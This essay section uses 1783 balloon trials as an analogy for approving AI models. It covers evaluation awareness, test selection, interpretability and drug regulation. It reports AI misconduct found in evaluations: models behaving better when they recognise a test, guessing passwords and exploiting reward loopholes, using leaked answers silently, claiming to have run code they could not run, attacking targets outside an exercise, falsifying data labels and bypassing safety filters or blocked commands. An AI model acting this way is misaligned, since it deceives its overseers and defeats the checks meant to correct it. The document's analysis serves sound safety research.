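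The size of the effect is uncertain. The two goals in the sepsis task conflict by design, because catching 95 per cent of cases means treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient on average. A low safety score therefore partly reflects a choice to save money, although letting most sepsis patients go home would still alarm a hospital. The model that annotated the transcripts was also given each run's result beforehand. It was instructed to count only behaviour it could quote, but it may still have searched more thoroughly for lapses in the bad runs. In addition, all five models belong to Anthropic's Claude family.

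### OpenAI's published cases

Researchers set up those failures on purpose, but OpenAI has also begun to publish unplanned ones. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reports that the company disclosed six in September 2026 and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally. It disclosed four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of these critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September the company had also warned more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models.

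These cases are strong evidence that the gap between tests and use is real. They do not give a failure rate, which would also require the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble. They also do not show how many of the agents had met conditions unlike those in their tests, and how many had failed in a rare way under familiar ones. The difference affects what a developer should do next, because more tests of the same kind will eventually turn up a rare failure, but a failure that depends on new conditions will stay hidden until somebody tests under those conditions or the agent meets them at work.

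The delay in detecting failures is worrying in itself, because an agent can misuse somebody's data many times before anyone reads the log. A developer who plans to learn from failures in use, as Charles learned from his burst balloon, has to find out about them quickly.

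## How testing an AI model differs from testing a balloon

Charles could learn from his burst balloon because it would have burst in the same way with or without spectators. A crew might take more care in front of a king, but an audience doesn't change how hot air and cloth behave. A language model may behave differently when it is tested, because it receives the test as text, and the text often reveals that it is a test.

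The argument starts from the balloons' success in their trials. A balloon's ascent is a fair sample of how it flies under the same conditions. A model can be approved on the same grounds only if its test results are also a fair sample of its behaviour.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked leading models to sort records of tests from records of ordinary use. The models did much better than chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). But a model that can tell the difference when asked may still not raise the question during a task.

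Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can search it for remarks about tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of that model, describes two such searches. For the first, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with Astra, while another model simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the tasks. The second search covered tests for deception and sabotage run by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, and found awareness in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned. Real coding tasks probably look less like tests than scenarios written to tempt a model into lying.

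Such a search misses any awareness that the model does not put into words. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this unstated awareness in six smaller models whose weights anyone can download. They recorded each model's internal numbers after it read that it was talking to a real user, and again after it read that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference over 16 such pairs as a gauge. Given one ordinary chat and one test question, they could use the gauge to identify the test question more than 70 per cent of the time in every model, at the layer where it worked best, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the gauge barely predicted which answers would contain one. The gauge may partly reflect style,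 since test questions don't read much like real chats.

Anthropic uses internal readouts too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company scores each session of its behavioural audit from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the readouts connect awareness of a test to something the model chose to do.

| Model | Task | Sign of awareness | Share |
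|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding tasks | Written reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding tasks | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests | Written reasoning | 41.1–50.6% |
| Six open-weight models | Honesty test | Model's output | 0.2–6.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's audit | Internal readouts, score of 6 or more | 35% |
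| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audit | Internal readouts, score of 6 or more | 43% |

The figures measure different things, so only rows with the same task and sign can be compared. In each such pair, the newer model shows more awareness.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Approval should depend on whether a model behaves the same when it recognises a test as when it doesn't, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. A model that recognises a test may still behave as usual, just as a learner driver may with an examiner in the car.

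The evidence on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested is mixed. In a 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI study of training against covert behaviour, Schoen and colleagues added or removed remarks about tests in models' written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that this changed how often the models acted covertly, but that Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects when they made similar changes to the reasoning of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models complied more often, by over one percentage point, when they believed their answers were being observed. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that awareness of being tested had so far had "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5.

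A small experiment on a newer model found a much larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but the design is good because, like Saussure with his hot iron, peralice changed one thing and kept the rest the same. If Fable 5.2 recognised a test without being told and reacted in the same way, the tester would underestimate its cheating almost fivefold.

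A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make it look worse than it is. OpenAI's system card includes results from very hard security exercises that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra on a simulated network. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the network might be simulated, sometimes for correct reasons. If it attacked only because it had worked out that nothing was real, the results overstate the danger. But AISI adds that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before overstepping their instructions. A model can therefore do real damage because it mistakes ordinary use for a test.

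A clean test record could be much weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure but always behaves well when it recognises a test, so that only the unrecognised tests count as evidence. If it recognises half the tests, 5,000 remain, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises only from 0.03 to 0.06 per cent. If it recognises 99 in 100, only 100 remain and the limit is 3 per cent. This assumes that the recognised tests are a random selection. They probably aren't, because a scenario that tempts a model to do something terrible is usually more contrived than a request to fix a bug, so the model may recognise exactly the tests that matter most.

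Testers have sometimes refused to rely on such results. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the model had opportunities for blackmail and worse. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model had often remarked on the test, and that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency. That autumn, Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Apollo has since had three days to test Astra, and it likewise does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence in either direction.

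OpenAI's coding simulation provides stronger evidence. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53 per cent fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57 per cent, so awareness stated in the reasoning cannot explain the improvement. Unstated awareness could still explain it, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misconduct than earlier models' reasoning did. The simulation is fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's rerun 42.6 per cent of the time, not far from the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

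### Selection on tests

The Montgolfiers also selected their designs, giving up steam and hydrogen and keeping what rose. Selecting this way did no harm, because rising was both the test and the goal, and a bag cannot rise in still air unless it is lighter than the air it displaces. An AI developer usually wants something harder to measure, such as honest and careful work, and trains the model on a substitute score, which the model can raise without doing better work.

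Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that a few of the training tasks opened on a login screen, but the prompt did not include the password. The scoring favoured runs in which the model guessed one, and the habit spread. In a later test with different tasks, Mythos 5.1 and all the earlier Claude models tried to guess passwords in every run. Anthropic then audited its training tasks for computer use and found that about half rewarded cheating or left room for it. It had checked new tasks beforehand, but with older models that were too weak to find some of the loopholes. On a test with the same loopholes, these models would have scored highly by exploiting them.

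Choosing the version of a model that scores best also inflates scores, even if no version cheats. If a developer trains 20 versions that all fail on 2 per cent of questions, and tests each on its own random sample of 1,000, the average version will fail 20 times, but the luckiest will fail only about 12 times. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, its failure rate will appear to be 1.2 per cent instead of 2. Testing the chosen version on fresh questions would remove this bias.

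A test made from an older model's failures is also unfair to that model. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on one prompt in a hundred, but on unrelated prompts. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model scores zero and the new one 99 per cent, although they are equally reliable. OpenAI builds some of its tests around such cases because they are hard, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It also says that one set of prompts was designed to defeat earlier models, so their lower scores are expected. Part of Astra's lead on such tests may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts.

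The best protection against a model having trained on its test is to use a test that did not exist during training. OpenAI built two for Astra. In one, another model has just blocked a command from the model being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the tested model meets a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for another way past it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. These results are better evidence than a score on familiar material, and the 19 per cent makes them more believable. But if OpenAI uses them to decide how to train its next model, the tests will no longer be independent of that training.

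Selection therefore weakens the first step of the argument when the argument is applied to AI. Selection can produce a good score even when the model has no awareness of the test, so checking for awareness does not remove the problem.

### One law for balloons and a new algorithm for each model

All hot-air balloons rise by the same physical law, so the ascent of one was evidence about the next, even when the brothers changed the size or the cloth.

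No comparable law is known for neural networks, and training can produce different learned algorithms that achieve the same score. Developers also deliberately change the training between versions, so one version's record can be a poor guide to the next. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on a forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra made none. In the coding simulation, Astra misbehaved less than Sol overall but was flagged more often for searching for passwords and keys. Claude Mythos 5.1 ignores explicit instructions less often than Opus 5, a slightly older Claude model, but cooperates with misuse a little more.

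Findings about models can go out of date just as fast. Four days before the Fable 5.2 experiment, peralice published a post about models that often keep cheating even when a test is obvious. Fable 5.2 was the first exception peralice had seen.

By November 1783 the crew could draw on ascents in several balloons, but somebody who approves a new AI model has only that model's own tests and whatever evidence carries over from its predecessors. Some usually does, since the same company often reuses its data and methods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think a severe hidden fault is unlikely. It also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Experience with earlier models is fair evidence, but the possibility of sudden change, also a fair point, limits how much that experience can show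 about a new model.

### A machine with thousands of uses

The balloon had to go up, carry its load and come down gently, and a dozen ascents tested all three. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that one model has helped move large software systems, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. But good results in physics are weak evidence of how the model would answer a frightened patient.

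Testing an AI model on 50 kinds of task, in 20 languages and with three sets of tools, means covering 3,000 combinations. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent in each one, a tester needs 3,000 trials per combination without a failure, or nine million altogether. Measuring only the average failure rate across all combinations would take far fewer trials, but the average could hide a combination that fails every time.

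In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1, an investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios, or roughly two per scenario. If both sessions are clean, the failure rate in that scenario could still be as high as 78 per cent. A session can contain dozens of conversations, which provides somewhat more evidence, but those conversations are hardly independent. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. It also says the audit covers several things badly, including very long tasks, languages other than English, teams of agents and tasks that cannot be done within the rules.

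It can even be unclear what a certifier is approving. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, but Fable has stricter filters, which can pass a conversation to a different model. In the audit, these handovers made behaviour slightly worse on several measures. Approving only the weights would therefore not cover the whole system that people use.

All this is an objection to the fourth step as it stands, because it does not specify what the AI system is for. A body could answer much of this objection by approving a narrow use. The X-ray network is much closer to the balloon in this respect than a general chatbot is.

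### Errors that nobody sees, in every copy

When a balloon failed in 1783, it usually tore, burned or came down, endangering the crew and anyone underneath. The official record of the November flight left out the burnt holes, but d'Arlandes could see them and use his sponge to put out the fire. His ability to notice and respond to the damage is part of what made it reasonable to let him fly, which is the third step of the argument.

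A model's error can look just like good work. Anthropic describes a session in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 produced two rewrites of the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, though it had no means of running anything. A user who liked the new opponent would have had no reason to doubt the report. In another test, the files for a coding task included the answer, and Mythos 5.1 used it without saying so 70.1 per cent of the time. The code may have been fine, but anyone who took it as evidence of the model's skill would have been misled.

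An error of this kind also recurs, because every copy of the model has the same weights. If a thousand hospitals use the X-ray network that relies on a printed mark, all of them have the fault at once, and a second opinion from another copy is worth very little. A bad seam in one balloon, by contrast, does not put a bad seam in a balloon sewn by another crew. Rare faults also become numerous when many copies are in use. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Mythos 5.1 found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with the checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions examined. At that rate, a billion completions could include up to 100,000 such cases.

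Approving a model therefore requires more than the king required before he consented to the flight. D'Arlandes and Pilâtre chose to take their risk, but a patient may not know that a network analyzed their X-ray.

### What a tester can do with a model but not with a balloon

In some ways, an AI model is easier to test than a balloon. A developer can copy a model exactly, test the copy under the worst conditions anyone can think of, delete it and start again from the original, whereas Étienne could not restore the September balloon after the storm and try it again in lighter rain. AI tests can also use simulated conditions. The network that Astra attacked for AISI was simulated, so no real company was harmed, but testing a balloon in a thunderstorm requires a real thunderstorm.

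An AI model can be tested thousands of times, which makes rare faults easier to find. Apollo ran one scenario, in which Astra had to label data for research, 10,000 times. Astra falsified labels in 17 runs. A test of only 100 runs would have had an 84 per cent chance of finding no falsified labels. From the 17 cases, Apollo can estimate the rate at between about 0.10 and 0.27 per cent, far more precisely than anyone in 1783 could estimate the danger of a flight. It also ran 20,000 control runs with a prompt explaining the harm inaccurate data would do, and found no false labels. By the 3/*n* rule, this puts the rate under that prompt below 0.015 per cent. However, all 30,000 runs concern one research task, and Astra may have recognised many of them as tests.

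Exact copies also allow fair comparisons. Two balloons that behaved differently might also have differed in cloth, fire and wind. OpenAI could give Sol and Astra the same conversation up to the same point and compare what each did next, 54,218 times. Anyone with access to a model can add or remove one sentence and repeat the run, as peralice did. The Mythos 5.2 system card doesn't estimate how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction, as cheema complains. The same method could provide that estimate. Because all copies share the same weights, a repair can reach every user at once, though the repaired model then needs testing again.

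These advantages strengthen the first step for AI, since a model can have far more trials than any balloon, under far better control. They matter even more for the fourth step, because a certifier doesn't have to rely on behavioural tests alone. A researcher can read every number inside a model while it works and change any of them. In four of their models, Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal numbers towards the "evaluator" side of their gauge while the model wrote. The model's remarks about being tested became more frequent or more explicit, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, even though the gauge had hardly predicted those remarks. The method is still crude, since strong pushes sometimes left a model producing nonsense or nothing at all.

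## What looking inside a model can add

Being able to read and change every number in a model helps a certifier only to the extent that someone has worked out what the numbers do.

The Montgolfiers understood some parts of how a balloon works much better than others, and knowledge of AI models is just as uneven. Engineers know a model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its units, and its training procedure, because they designed both. Researchers have found some of the features and circuits that training produced. Features are patterns of activity that go with a recognisable concept, and circuits are groups of features that interact to do a particular job. Most of the learned algorithm is still unknown. The online essay *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* makes the same distinction, and Anthropic admits in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that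 "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that our ignorance of how AI systems work is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The Montgolfier balloon is at least a small precedent, because it flew before its makers understood what lifted it.

One reader of the online essay objected that nobody understands the weather or the inside of a rocket's exhaust in such detail either. Engineers cannot steer burning exhaust gas, but they can change the rocket, and developers routinely change a model by changing its training. However, training can also teach a model things nobody intended, as Anthropic found when its models learned to guess passwords.

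### How a model added 36 and 59

The best-known attempt to recover part of a learned algorithm concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reproduce the activity of Haiku's neurons using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them. For arithmetic, they gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. They then used a program to trace which features strengthened which others as Haiku produced an answer.

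Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. In the approximate route, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other route uses only the last digits. A feature that works like an entry in an addition table responds to a 6 and a 9 and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95.

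Combining a rough estimate of the answer with an exact calculation of its last digit gives an exact result. The estimate only has to narrow the answer to between 90 and 100, because 95 is the only whole number in that range that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method, which children learn at school. When they traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same two routes as before.

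Étienne was in a similar position when he blamed the descent at Annonay on gas escaping through the buttonholes. His machine worked, and when asked why, he gave the explanation that the chemistry of his day made natural. Haiku's explanation also came from elsewhere, because it had learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, while training for correct answers had produced the two routes separately. But Étienne could have put a thermometer in his balloon, whereas nothing suggests that Haiku examined its own workings before it answered. Models may not always lack this kind of access. An October 2025 study listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's page for this kind of research, gives evidence that language models can report on some of their internal states.

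A tester who believed Haiku's false description would concentrate on sums with carries and might miss errors in other sums. In the schoolbook method, the typical slip is a forgotten carry, which makes the answer ten too small and can happen only in sums that need a carry. In the two-route method, a bad rough estimate could make the answer ten too small or ten too large, even in a sum without a carry, such as 31 + 42.

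The real mechanism also explains the model's behaviour on text that contains no written sums. The table entry for 6 and 9 is active in lists of astronomical measurements, where the next time can be predicted by adding a typical interval to the last one. It is also active in scientific references. If a journal's first volume came out in 1960, for example, volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. Haiku's answer about carrying would not have led anyone to look for an addition table in these places.

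### Altering one part at a time

A trace like this is only a hypothesis, because the researchers made it from the second network and not from Haiku. To test it, they intervened in the original model. In an intervention, a researcher uses a hypothesis about what a component does to predict how changing it will affect the model's behaviour, then changes only that component and checks the prediction. Saussure applied the same logic when he used a hot iron to supply heat without smoke.

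If the entry for 6 and 9 supplied the last digit of the year in the reference to volume 36, replacing it with the entry for 9 and 9 should make the year end in 8. When Lindsey and colleagues made this change, the model's prediction went from 1995 to 1998.

They tested a longer chain with the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. It might also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from some similar sentence. The correct answer fits both. The trace suggested that the model did go through Texas, and the interventions put that to the test:

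| Alteration | Expected if the model goes through Texas | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | Texas features weaken, features for naming a capital do not | As expected, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model stops naming capitals | It completes the sentence with something else |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" ones | The model answers "Sacramento" | It answers "Sacramento" |

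The last row is the most informative. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a model that relied only on a memorised link should still have answered "Austin". However, Lindsey and colleagues think that such a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route. The experiment shows that the Texas step affects the answer, but not that the answer depends on that step alone.

Lindsey and colleagues tried the same thing on a medical case. A woman 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure and pain under the ribs on the right, and the model must choose one more symptom to ask about. Haiku chose disturbed vision, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The word "pre-eclampsia" was not in the prompt, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku chose loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis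 it had features for. The researchers warn that this was one textbook case and does not justify leaving diagnosis to a model.

Interventions have their own weaknesses. The changes are often unnaturally strong. To turn a request for an opposite into a request for a synonym, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their usual strength, and a change that large may show what a component can do when forced rather than what it normally does. Some of the agreement is also guaranteed because the method holds part of the network fixed. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in what the model finally writes. Those changes didn't always occur, and when they planted a rhyme word in the model before it wrote the second line of a couplet, the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time.

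"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" acknowledges that its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples are the successes. Even in those cases, the method captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. It doesn't explain attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier words the model draws on.

### Convincing explanations that were wrong

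In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. A scan divides a brain into thousands of small volumes, and if each of 10,000 volumes has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 500 will seem to respond. The standard analysis did not correct for these false alarms.

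Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. Several of its main methods, including the kind of feature-finding that Lindsey and colleagues used, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Such networks have no learned algorithm to explain. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives. An obvious first test is to run the same method on an untrained network.

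A stand-in network can also match the original model's output perfectly but mislead, because it reaches the right answer by steps that the original doesn't take. Anthropic's researchers call this mechanistic unfaithfulness. A believer in Montgolfier's gas would have had the same problem, because his theory matched the lift he measured at Annonay but not the lift on a hot day.

If its author is right, the most consequential case concerns superposition, an idea that shaped the field for years. Researchers used it to explain neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs, such as one in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cats and cars. On this theory, a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons, so the neurons make no sense until somebody separates the concepts. That is why Lindsey and colleagues built a second network.

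Nick Cammarata, who helped find the circuit that introduced superposition in 2019, now thinks he misread it. The circuit seemed to show a car detector spreading into a set of neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing the car there for later neurons to retrieve. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata writes that no later neuron retrieves it, and that to his knowledge nobody ever published a second circuit of this kind. He also now believes that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

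Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis, and it may be wrong too. But the two readings of that circuit cannot both be right, though capable people found each convincing. The results on addition and on Dallas are better supported than the theory behind the method, because the researchers checked them by changing the original model.

### How far this had changed by late 2026

Cammarata, who works at the AI interpretability startup Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, have one main job if their positive and negative responses are counted separately. He puts the unexplained share at 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of the neurons it studied, even by its most generous measure. He admits that the 90 per cent figure depends on what one counts as a single job.

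In November his colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more careful test on a newer Qwen model. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model, given only the description, could tell a passage that activated the neuron from a random one with 95 per cent accuracy. The agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. This is impressive because a description that only fitted existing examples would be little help in writing stronger ones.

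The 95 per cent figure is easier to overrate. Suppose a neuron responds to one passage in 1,000, and a description of it is right for 95 per cent of the passages that trigger the neuron and 95 per cent of those that don't. The description would produce about 50 false alarms for every correct one. It would be good enough for learning what the neuron is for, but poor for monitoring a model in use.

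Other researchers were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, whose team studies interpretability at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

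The figures of 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent probably measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons that somebody can label. Hilton seems to mean knowing how the parts together produce the model's behaviour, which is closer to knowing the learned algorithm. Someone could label every part of a pocket watch and still be unable to explain why it gains five minutes a day. Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results hold for those companies' models, whose architectures are secret.

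While Goodfire was growing more hopeful about understanding whole networks, two of the teams that had shared that aim were turning to narrower ones. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said one reason was Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, in which pushing the model's internal numbers in one direction had worked better than more complex methods.

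Anthropic's team followed a year later. Its main aim used to be a full understanding of how models work, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), but it now concentrates on uses within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour as it happens and finding its cause afterwards. One of the team's newer tools, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts a model is representing partway through its calculation. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as Texas in the Dallas example.

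By the end of 2026, researchers could label far more of a model's parts than in 2023, and could often find out why it had done a particular thing. They still could not write out the algorithm of any leading model, and some of the people best placed to try no longer had that as their main goal.

### Finding a fault that somebody planted

A certifier would most like to know whether looking inside a model can find a fault that the tests missed. This is hard to measure with natural faults, because nobody knows how many there were to find. Anthropic avoided this problem by planting a fault. Amodei describes an exercise in which a "red team" gave a model the kind of fault that leads it to exploit a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

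This is better evidence than a researcher's feeling of understanding, because the red team could check the answers. It doesn't show that the teams needed to look inside the model, since some may have succeeded by other means. To measure what interpretability contributes, Anthropic would have to give the same model to similar teams, some with interpretability tools and some without, and compare how many found the fault and how quickly.

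Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. The blue teams knew that something was wrong, so they could keep looking until they found it, whereas an inspector whose model seems fine has to decide when to stop. The red team also chose its fault and trained the model to have it. A fault that arose from thousands of badly scored training tasks might be fainter, or might consist of many small habits with no common cause.

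Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault, and an audit finds four out of five planted faults without ever raising a false alarm. If it finds natural faults equally often, a model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of having one. If it finds only one natural fault in five, the chance is about 8 per cent, only slightly lower than the 10 per cent before the audit. An inspector who knows only how well the audit finds planted faults cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

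Developers could narrow the gap by planting many kinds of fault, including faint ones, and by mixing in healthy models so that the teams don't know whether there is anything to find. They would need many audits, because by the rule for successful trials, even if the teams found the planted fault in twelve audits out of twelve, their miss rate could still be as high as 22 per cent.

### Whether interpretability can be relied on

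Amodei's case for interpretability starts from the worry that a model might deceive people, which would make its answers poor evidence. He compares relying on them to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He wants something like a medical scan that would have a high probability of revealing a tendency to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that attackers could exploit. It might also put limits on the errors a model can make, which no feasible number of tests can do for very rare errors. In April 2025 he was willing to bet strongly that such a scan would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

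A few weeks later Nanda, who had once held a similar view to Amodei's, replied in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He first presented the essay as an answer to the claim that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception, then corrected himself because Amodei had made a weaker claim. Nanda agrees that a clever model could fake good behaviour and that faking its internal processes looks harder. But he objects that people hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and forget to apply it to interpretability, whose tools make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything.

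Nanda is especially doubtful that looking inside a model can prove something is absent. Finding a circuit for deception would be good evidence of deception, but a search could also miss one that exists. He asks how much of a model someone would have to understand before relying on such a search, and whether even 99.99 per cent would be enough. If a model had 30 million features and researchers understood 99.9 per cent of them, 30,000 would remain unexplained, and a fault could easily be among those.

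In the discussion of Nanda's essay, one reader suggested that anyone who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. Another agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to cover. A third thought complete understanding was unnecessary, and that it would be enough to know whether a model's level of deception was high and rising or low and falling. That would be much easier to find out, provided that models tend towards one of those two states, which nobody has shown.

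A researcher who works on controlling untrustworthy models argued that even if somebody found deception by looking inside one, it might be hard to convince anyone else without an example of bad behaviour. This matters because certification rests on stated evidence, and a regulator who hears that feature number 18,000,000 was unusually active will reasonably ask what the model did.

Nanda concluded that interpretability should be used alongside other checks. If two checks each miss a fifth of faults, and do so independently, only one fault in 25 gets past both. Looking inside a model is a promising second check because it may fail in different cases from a behavioural test. Nanda later became more pessimistic about the most ambitious version of interpretability. In a summary of his views, Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, describes it as "probably dead".

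Developments since then have not clearly favoured either man. Anthropic's team no longer makes full understanding its main aim, which is roughly what Nanda would have advised. But he had also thought that reading a model's written reasoning was probably an easier way to catch misbehaviour than looking inside, and that method is getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found a change in the same direction in Astra. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, testers have a greater need for some way to see inside, even an unreliable one.

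If a researcher finds a feature for the printed mark in the X-ray network, and suppressing that feature changes the diagnoses, a hospital should not use the network, however well it scored. If the researcher finds no such feature, the hospital has learned much less and still needs the test with the mark covered.

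## How medicines and aircraft are approved, and whether the mechanism must be known

Hospitals give patients many treatments that nobody can fully explain. An American company can sell a drug that does well enough in trials even if it doesn't know how the drug works. Aircraft makers, by contrast, have to trace their most critical software back to written requirements. Someone who wants to approve an AI system on test results alone can cite medicine as a precedent, and an opponent can cite aviation.

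### What a drug maker has to prove

A 1938 law let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keep unsafe drugs off the market. In 1962 Congress added a requirement that new drugs work, as the Supreme Court explains in an opinion on FindLaw. Drug makers must show this with "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations".

A well-controlled trial separates the drug's effect from other reasons patients might improve or seem to improve. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for drug makers, lists spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation among these reasons. Trials usually assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, and keep patients and doctors from knowing who got which. Like Saussure's experiment, such a trial is a behavioural test, and can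 show that a drug works without showing how.

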